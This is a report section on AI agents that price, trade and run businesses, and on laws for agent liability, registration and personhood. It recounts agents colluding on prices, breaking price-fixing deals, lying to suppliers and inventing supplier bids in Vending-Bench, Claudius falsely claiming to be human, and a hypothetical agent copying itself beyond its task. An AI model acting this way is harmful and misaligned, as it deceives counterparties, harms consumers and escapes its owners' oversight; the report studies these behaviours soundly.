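Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set the prices. They ran the market 42 times for 300 rounds each, using one set of instructions in half the runs and a second set in the other half. Each agent saw its own sales and profits, both firms' past prices, and notes it had written for itself. Both sets of instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or revealed that the rival was also an AI.

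One set repeated the importance of profit, and the other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, and they fell by about as much when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

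### Does the collusion survive in more realistic markets?

Real competitors differ in their software, their data and how much they care about the future. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. In their experiments, a patient agent is one instructed to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
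|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers made collusion harder, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

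Other experiments suggest that having different pricing agents or more firms offers less protection. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when firms used different kinds of pricing agent. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where firms choose how much to produce, prices stayed above the competitive level even in markets with five and six firms run by GPT-4. There may be no fixed number of competitors that ensures competitive prices.

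Companies will also tune their software for profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that refining agents' instructions for profit alone made tacit collusion more stable, and that the collusion carried over to markets the agents had not seen.

Replacing the software may not restore competition either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran a small pilot of five markets with GPT-6-Luna agents, which colluded in three. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level. When the researchers replaced one or both agents in the colluding markets, prices usually rose above the collusive range, because new agents started near the highest price their instructions mentioned. Some apparent collusion may therefore be poor pricing, which competent rivals could exploit.

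Evidence from real markets is limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted them. This result fits the experiments, but the stations used software that predates language models.

### What competition law could do about it

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. In these experiments the agents only observe prices, so there is no agreement to find, and the firms' owners may not know about the collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still charge close to the monopoly price.

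Regulating the instructions would be difficult, because harmless-looking changes in wording had large effects. Authorities can do more about the conditions that make collusion easier. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software to landlords, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data supports that approach. They also suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give competitors the same pricing objectives.

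Another option is to make firms responsible for understanding their software. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whose 2026 speech Fish and colleagues quote, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". An authority could go further and run a firm's pricing agent in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts, a test it could not run on a human sales director. But the law would still have to define an offence that doesn't depend on an agreement, without penalising firms whose prices are high because their costs are high.

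### Planning with AGI

If a few giant firms already planned most production internally, a government might question whether it needed separate firms. Wei Dai thinks some countries could nationalise their productive resources, put them under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused to do so.

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners could not use machinery and materials efficiently, because these goods would have no genuine prices without private owners to trade them. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the board would never have the necessary knowledge. AGI would weaken Hayek's argument if it could collect and process that knowledge.

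It does less to answer Mises. *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), a polemical post on the Property and Freedom Society's libertarian site, argues that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people because it and everyone it deals with own property and can calculate profit and loss. Amazon can compare its plans with prices that other people set, and it loses money when it is wrong. A planner that owned everything would have no such check, even if an AGI could estimate the value of steel without a market in steel.

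The planner would also depend on people to tell it what they want. A hospital competing with a factory for electricity has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Better computation solves some such problems. Shahidi and colleagues describe matching procedures in which one side, such as job seekers, gains nothing by lying about its preferences. These procedures need long rankings of options, which are tedious for people to write but which AI agents could write for them. Deciding how much steel or health care to produce is much harder than matching people to existing jobs. It involves trade-offs between people's interests, and more computing power cannot settle whose interests should count for more.

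### AI as a commons

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject a growth-driven market. They argue that AI built in an economy whose goal is endless growth will pursue that goal too, at the expense of people and the environment, and that competition and the pursuit of profit reward speed over safety. They also argue that technology alone cannot fix these problems, because firms tend to use the savings from greater efficiency to produce more.

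Their alternative draws on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing, equality and sustainability instead of a higher GDP. Its supporters argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that output remains closely tied to energy and material use. O'Neill and colleagues would therefore cap resource use and have AI help provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. They would treat AI as a commons, a resource that a community governs together, and favour tools that help people act for themselves over autonomous agents.

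On this view, the goal of production is a political question, one that the efficiency arguments for markets and for giant firms both leave out. A commons could also stop a private developer from charging whatever it liked for something that costs almost nothing to copy.

The compute needed to run a model is harder to share than the model itself. Open weights already make some models available to anyone, but two hospitals cannot use the same chip at the same moment. A commons would need rules for dividing up data centres and electricity, and people would exaggerate their needs under those rules just as they would under a planner's. Somebody would also have to decide how much is enough and enforce that limit against people who wanted more.

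Whoever controlled that allocation, whether a public board or a company, would have great power over everyone else. Countries would also face pressure to abandon the caps. If Wei Dai is right that centralised AGI economies would out-compete others, a country that limited its use of AI could fall behind economically and militarily unless its rivals accepted similar limits.

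## How do present AI agents behave when they trade and run businesses?

In the pricing experiments, AI agents only set prices. Running a business also means finding suppliers, answering customers, managing stock and sometimes hiring staff. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has let them do all of this since 2025, first in simulations and office vending machines and now in a shop and a café.

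### Can they make a profit?

In the best-documented early trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, but Claudius was not told this.

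Claudius lost money. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were almost all of its customers. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and for a day or so it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

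Other machines did little better that year. By August 2025 Andon Labs was running seven, with total sales of more than $14,000. They made no meaningful profit even though people regularly stepped in to help, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Results improved in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius, running on newer models, opened machines in New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools and a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, as one would expect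 in a company staffed by copies of one model.

Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench 2, allows models to be compared over time. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It must deal with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds, and its score is its average final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score in November 2025 was $5,478, according to *Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 passed $8,000 in February 2026, as Futurism reported, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The record doubled in eight months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But $11,182 is about 18% of the $63,000 that *Vending-Bench* gives as the theoretical optimum.

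The shop and the café have done much worse. Both opened in April 2026. In each, an agent recruits staff, orders stock and sets the work schedule, while people do the physical work. The figures come from Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AJC (2026), and Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

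| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Luna, running on Claude | Mona, running on Google's Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | About $21,000 |
| Money left | $60,000 in September | Under $5,000 in May |
| Sales | Far below the cost of running the AI | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days in November |

Set-up costs explain much of the café's early spending, but not why running Mona cost at least as much as the day's revenue on many days in November. Mona had arranged electricity, internet access, supplier accounts and a permit for outdoor seating. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blames the model's limited working memory, because Mona forgot what it had already ordered.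 Luna made a more basic mistake by stocking the shop with board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers that few people want to buy.

A simulated vending machine gets customers automatically if its stock and prices are sensible, but a real shop has to attract them. Neither business has a human-run equivalent, so nobody knows how a person would have done with the same budget and premises. Andon Market's rent alone is $250 a day, and Luna estimates in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* that the shop needs about $500 a day in sales to break even, which many human shopkeepers would also struggle to reach.

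### Customers and staff who ask for too much

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. By the second phase, it dealt well with honest customers but was still easy to trick. One employee claimed, without evidence, that part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive agent. After more prompting, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive.

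Strangers did more damage when the *Wall Street Journal* let its reporters use a machine that had a starting balance of $1,000 and its own chief executive agent. They persuaded it to give away its stock, and it bought a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish before it ran out of money. The machine ran on 2025 models. Rising scores on Vending-Bench are weak evidence that newer models would resist such persuasion, because language models play the customers and suppliers in that test and may be less inventive than the reporters.

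In 2026 the staff of the shop and the café won concessions from Luna and Mona without using tricks. The two agents approved all 26 requests for leave, according to *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), by the Chinese popular-science outlet 果壳. One approval closed the shop for a day, although the employee had been willing to come in. Mona offered a barista more pay than the barista had asked for. Luna issued no formal warnings, although staff arrived late 27 times.

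Employees may see nothing wrong with this. A clerk at Andon Market called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But an agent is supposed to act for its owner, and here it gave the owner's money to whoever was talking to it. A company could correct this with stricter instructions or training, but the agent might then be too hard on people.

### Stronger agents get better terms

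When agents bargain with each other, a better one may gain at somebody else's expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this on the company's own staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

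The researchers ran the market three more times without carrying out the trades. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user 12% to 13% of that price per deal. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

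Haiku's users did not notice its failings. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who used each model once, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This matters because competition usually relies on customers leaving bad suppliers, and they won't leave an agent if they can't see its failings.

Users could not make up the difference with better instructions either. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect on whether items sold or on their price, once the researchers adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher starting prices. Anthropic notes that this somewhat conflicts with research by Imas and two colleagues, who found that how people instruct their agents affects the results.

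In Project Deal, volunteers from one company traded second-hand goods with colleagues. Used bicycles have no fixed price, so there is more to bargain over than in a supermarket, but the same is true of salaries, rents and business contracts, where the sums are much larger. The advantage of a better agent depends on the gap between the two agents, so it would disappear if everyone used equally good ones. If the best agents stayed expensive, the advantage would persist, and people who were already rich would get better terms on everything they negotiated.

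Equally good agents could cause another problem, which Hadfield and Koh take from bargaining theory. A person can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to reach a deal, and software makes it easy to design one. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a chair and a buyer would pay $60, so a sale creates $20 of value. If each side's agent insists on at least $15 of that value, there is no deal and the $20 is lost.

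Agents may also choose badly when there is no bargaining. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when searching was easy, but every model tended to accept the first offer it received. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. If shopping agents kept doing this, businesses would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in better products.

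### Rules and promises

In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, agents run rival machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the test, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

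Existing competition law could deal with this price-fixing more easily than with the silent collusion in the pricing experiments, because the agents made an explicit agreement and their emails would be evidence of it.

Newer models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs caught Opus 4.6 and 4.7 deceiving others, but its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by their successor, which also joined fewer price cartels and made less money. In June, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 later invented supplier bids while setting its record, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

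Agents can succeed without dishonesty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved almost faultlessly in a spring 2026 round and won by charging lower prices, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Agents in the simulation are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so the results are a poor guide to how the same models would treat a real supplier under milder instructions. But some businesses will give their agents similar instructions.

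In the real businesses, agents have broken rules mostly through ignorance or forgetfulness. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to lock in a price for onions delivered months later, until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Luna let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month, although local law forbids working seven days in a row.

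Luna also forgot rules it had written itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) and 果壳 report that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after researchers reminded it of its own staff policy. The case led to warnings about "robo-bosses", according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs says that Luna warned the employee repeatedly, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), while 果壳 says that none of Luna's warnings were formal.

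A person spotted the problem in each of these cases. People can constantly watch two shops and a few vending machines, but catching problems would be much harder if agents ran thousands of businesses.

### Whose money and whose contracts

Every agent in these trials used somebody else's legal identity. Claudius could create links for customers to pay in advance, but Anthropic gave it no way to spend money, so a human had to approve every purchase. Luna has more freedom, including a corporate credit card, but Andon Labs obtained the permits and committed to the three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff Luna recruits and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). In Project Deal, Anthropic provided the budgets and paid out the remainder as gift cards, and the employees handed over their own belongings.

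These arrangements needed no new law, because the company behind the agent is responsible for it. They work as long as that company has enough money and can stop the agent.

Andon Labs also tolerates losses that would close most businesses, because it runs the shop and the café as research. An ordinary owner would probably have replaced Mona by the summer. In a real market, more profitable agents would soon replace those that gave away stock and pay rises. But this competition would not remove an agent that profited by deceiving suppliers unless somebody caught it.

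Owners with their own money at stake will soon provide more evidence. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents email, telephone and banking access so that they can run any company. Forgetful ordering should matter less as models improve, and an AGI would by definition manage stock at least as well as a person. Stronger agents could still have an advantage over weaker ones, and agents could still be tempted to break promises when doing so is profitable.

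A few shops cannot show how an economy full of AI-run businesses would behave. Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may fail for similar reasons, so one failure could set off others. No trial has yet tested that, or what happens when an agent owes money to hundreds of strangers and the company behind it cannot pay.

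## What rules would AI agents need to own, contract and answer for harm?

People can trade with strangers because someone who breaks a contract has to pay compensation. This only works if the party that broke it can still be found and owns something a court can seize. It also helps if the party that made the promise is the one that does the work.

A plumber meets these conditions automatically because he has one body and one bank account, does the job and receives the payment, and will probably still live nearby next year. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) point out that a service contract bundles together a lasting identity, a skill, a duty to perform, control of the work, liability and a claim to payment. The bundle suits people, who have to learn their skills and cannot copy them, but with software a different party could hold each part.

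### One copied skill under three sets of rules

Gurney and Morstatter built a small simulation to show this, in which sixteen providers sell route planning to eight customers. Under each of three sets of rules, the researchers made one exact copy of each provider's planning software, then ran 64 prepaid tasks with enough compute for four at a time.

| | Copy is a new supplier | Copy is licensed capacity | Copy is a successor |
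|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who has to do the task | The copy | A temporary program with no account | The original and the copy jointly |
| Who receives the payment | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the task |
| Economic participants, including customers | 40 | 24 | 40 |

All 64 tasks succeeded under each set of rules, with the same routes and completion times, so someone watching only the software could not tell how many parties were in the market or who owed what to whom.

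Nothing failed in the simulation, so it doesn't show how the rules would affect a customer with a complaint. Suppose a copy plans a bad route that costs a customer $10,000, and the original provider has $50,000. If the copy is a new supplier with $100, the customer recovers $100. If it is licensed capacity, it is a temporary program with no money, and the customer gets nothing unless the law makes the original provider pay. If it is a successor and shares the debt with the original provider as they shared the task, the customer recovers everything. A provider free to choose would avoid the successor arrangement, so legislators would have to decide which rules apply.

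### Making the owner or developer pay

The simplest answer is to treat AI agents as property and hold a person or company liable for what they do. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that existing law can do this even when an agent seems to act on purpose. Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they have always inferred it from behaviour or attributed one party's intent to another. They could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to an identifiable human or company without asking whether the agent has a mind.

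Holding the owner liable works well when the owner gave a harmful instruction or took too little care, but less well when the instruction was vague. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that an employer normally answers only for what an agent does within its authority. If an owner tells an AI agent to make $1 million, it is hard to say what lies outside its authority, and the owner can't foresee most of what it will do.

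Legislators could impose strict liability, under which an agent's owner pays for any damage it causes, however careful the owner was. Owners would then use agents only where they expected the benefits to exceed the harm. But strict liability doesn't help if the owner is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find.

It can also be unclear who should count as responsible. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, raises this question for cases where someone fine-tunes a model or merges it with another developer's model. Anyone can run the open-source OpenClaw agents on their own computer with whatever model they like. The original developer may have had no say in what such an agent does, and the user may barely understand how it works.

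Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that holding humans liable for harm done by AI agents would not be enough, even if an agent's owner were rich and careful. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but only the employee knows what he is planning, and he can prevent the crime by not committing it. The law therefore punishes the employee, and sometimes Walmart too. They want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly as well.

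An employer can't change an employee's character, but a developer can retrain a model, test it in thousands of simulated situations and withdraw the copies it controls. Holding developers liable could therefore prevent more harm than holding employers liable does, although this depends on how well training works.

### Registering agents

A court has to find out which agent acted, and for whom, before it can decide who should pay. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this chain connected to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection. Owners and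 developers have little reason to make such chains easier to trace, since they might be liable for what investigators find.

One solution is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a human or company that accepts responsibility for it. Hadfield and Koh note that legal identity for people was also invented. The Qin state imposed surnames on its population in the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court. Companies today must register before they can use the courts.

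A similar rule for AI agents might need little policing, because most businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents if courts didn't uphold contracts with them. The rule would affect fraudsters less, because their agents don't need courts to uphold their contracts.

A register could also record how agents have behaved, so that businesses could avoid those that break their promises. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should put an agent on a blacklist permanently, and warn that such systems can fail if agents can erase or falsify their records. An owner could also delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one under a new name, so the record would have to be tied to something harder to replace, such as the owner or a large deposit.

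Governments could go beyond registration and license agents for particular jobs, much as they license doctors. An agent might need special training and tests before it could give legal advice or manage a power grid.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like any other corporation, it would be a legal person. It would work as follows:

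1. The owners register the company and disclose who they are, and the state issues it with a secure digital key.
2. The owners give the key to an AI manager.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $500.
4. An action legally counts as the company's only if it carries a certificate from that key.

A court would then need to count only the companies, however many copies of an AI acted for them. If 17 copies used the same company's key to sign contracts, a customer would have one defendant, with known assets and owners.

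The A-corp is also meant to influence the agents. An agent needs money and compute to pursue any goal, and a court could take both from a company that broke the law. A manager that wanted to keep these resources would avoid lawsuits and give wide powers only to agents that shared its goals. Companies that chose their agents badly would lose their money and close. Like fines on corporations, these incentives don't depend on consciousness.

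Bankruptcy does not reliably remove A-corps that behave badly, though, because one that profited by deceiving its suppliers, as some agents did in the vending machine simulations, would stay in business.

Owners could also give an A-corp very few assets, so that it would have little to lose. Suppose an AI-run company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, and a safety measure costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance.

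| Company | Expected annual cost without the measure | Expected annual cost with the measure | Does the measure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $10 million | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Has only $1 million | $10,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Has only $1 million, but must buy full insurance at a fair price | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

The measure prevents $50,000 of expected damage a year for $20,000, but a company with only $1 million at stake saves $5,000 by adopting it. Without insurance, a company would need more than $4 million in assets before the measure saved it more than it cost. Compulsory insurance fixes this if the insurer can check whether the company has adopted the measure and sets the premium accordingly. Human-owned shell companies raise the same problem today, but AI agents could set them up faster and in larger numbers.

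Another objection is that an AI agent may not care about penalties. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that fines influence an ordinary corporation because its managers fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. The threat of losing compute could deter an AI agent in a similar way, but only if the agent cares what happens after its current task. Mona, the café agent, forgot what it had already ordered, so a lawsuit two years away would hardly have influenced it. Better agents will plan further ahead, so penalties may influence them more, but they will also be better at hiding assets.

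The economist Shruti Rajagopalan objects to the whole approach, arguing in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and, more recently, rivers. But they all acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has human owners, but no human officeholder makes its daily decisions.

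Legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. He also suggests they could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could require registration for access to their markets and data centres. That would put pressure on companies that wanted American customers, for example, but less on companies that didn't need large countries' markets or data centres.

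### Argentina's bill

Argentina may become the first country to test some of these rules. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 corporations law and allow companies run by AI agents or robots, with or without human shareholders. President Javier Milei argued in the *Financial Times* that AI systems acting independently in unpredictable conditions could not exist without limited liability, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He also says a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate.

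The bill relies on humans more than this suggests. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human founder with unlimited liability for its initial obligations. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Critics doubt that the founder's liability would be worth much once the company was making decisions that nobody fully understood.

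In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues support the bill's general idea but criticise its details. The bill would require an automated company to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for the harm its agents caused. But it does not provide for digital keys, a suitable public register or disclosure of the ultimate owners, so a victim might never find out which company to sue.

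A Senate committee resumed work on the bill in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). It had still not become law in late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it could turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

If shareholders are optional, wealth could end up with no human owner, a problem the A-corp avoids. Suppose a company with no shareholders starts with $1 million and reinvests an 8% return every year. After a century it has about $2.2 billion. If the economy has grown by 3% a year, the company's share of it has grown more than 100-fold. Human fortunes can grow this way too, but people spend money and divide it among their heirs.

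Like this company, American private foundations can last forever without shareholders, and the law generally requires them to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The same rule would limit the company's growth to roughly that of the economy. Requiring human owners would be simpler, but the profits might then go to very few people.

### Rights that give AI a reason to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein make a separate argument for AI rights, based on the risk from powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. If people can switch such a system off or take its possessions, it has a reason to attack them first, and people who realise this have a reason to attack it. Rights to own property and enforce contracts would give both sides something to lose by attacking.

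The table illustrates the argument with made-up payoffs.

| | Both keep the peace | One side attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 3 each | Attacker 5, victim 0 | 1 each |
| Peaceful trade worth 10 to each side | 13 each | Attacker 5, victim 0 | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With trade, a side that expects peace gets a payoff of 13 by keeping the peace and only 5 by attacking. Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. Rights matter because an AI that can't keep its earnings or collect its debts has nothing to gain from trade.

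In this example, peace holds only if trade is worth more than 2 to each side. That may be true of an AI system that can resist humans but still depends on their work. It is much less certain for an AGI that can do every job itself. As with comparative advantage and wages, there may always be some gain from trade, but it could be tiny. The gain from attacking would also rise as AI became more powerful. The argument is therefore strongest while each side still needs the other, and weakest for the most capable systems.

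Property rights could also make AI more dangerous by helping it accumulate money and influence, though AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful system might gain both without legal rights. It also warns that if AI systems could vote, a company could create huge numbers of voters by copying them. The law could let AI systems own property or sign contracts without letting them vote, as it already does with corporations.

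### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction from Argentina. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers.

The laws cover more than AI. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any government body from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, a plant, a body of water or the weather. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

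Some of the bills go further. Ohio's would bar AI from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would make users liable (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). It defines AI as anything able to simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving, which could include a chess program (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*). A House committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Missouri's bill would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marriage (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

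These laws change little for now, because AI systems already have no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from granting AI systems personhood. They may not prevent AI-run companies, since a corporation is already a legal person, and AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws don't address who may run one. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from running companies. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires corporate directors to be human.

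Supporters of denying personhood to AI want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. This is a reasonable aim, but denying personhood doesn't by itself establish who has to pay. Ohio's bill makes users liable, although a user may have less money and less control than the developer.

The Regulatory Review mainly criticises these laws and bills for having no expiry date and no provision for a scientific review. It suggests that legislators could ban AI personhood for ten years and then vote again. That would keep companies from shifting blame now, while leaving the question open for systems that don't yet exist. Utah's law also faces a legal challenge from the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, which argues that it violates the separation of powers.

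### A separate market for agents

Governments could limit where agents trade instead of changing their legal status. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "sandbox economy", in which AI agents trade mainly with one another. They expect that without intervention, this economy will develop by accident rather than by design, and that money and problems will pass easily between it and the human economy. Luna, the shop agent with a corporate credit card, already operates without any barrier between it and the human economy.

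The main reason for a barrier is to contain failures. Hadfield and Koh cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Agents using similar models could make similar mistakes in many markets at once, before people could step in.

One option is to give agents their own currency and limit how much of it anyone can exchange for dollars. Suppose the limit is $5 million a day for each account. If an agent steals $100 million worth of the currency and investigators take two days to notice, it can exchange at most $10 million before then. But an honest business that has earned $100 million would have to wait 20 days to get all of its money.

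A tighter limit would contain failures better but make the market less useful. With a complete seal, agents could trade only with one another, so none could book a real hotel room. A partial seal would not contain every failure, because people could sell credits privately for dollars, and agents that learned to collude inside the market could use the same methods outside it. Regulators would still need to know who owned each agent, so a separate market would not remove the need for registration.

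Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving everyone's agents the same starting budget, so that rich people could not outbid everyone else for scarce resources. But in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents still got worse prices even though budgets were equal.

### Who checks the work

Many of these rules depend on people checking what agents do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini and colleagues, argues that people's capacity to check this work will become the main limit on growth. The cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, but people can't check results much faster than they do now. Good checking also takes experience, and someone has to accept responsibility if the result is wrong.

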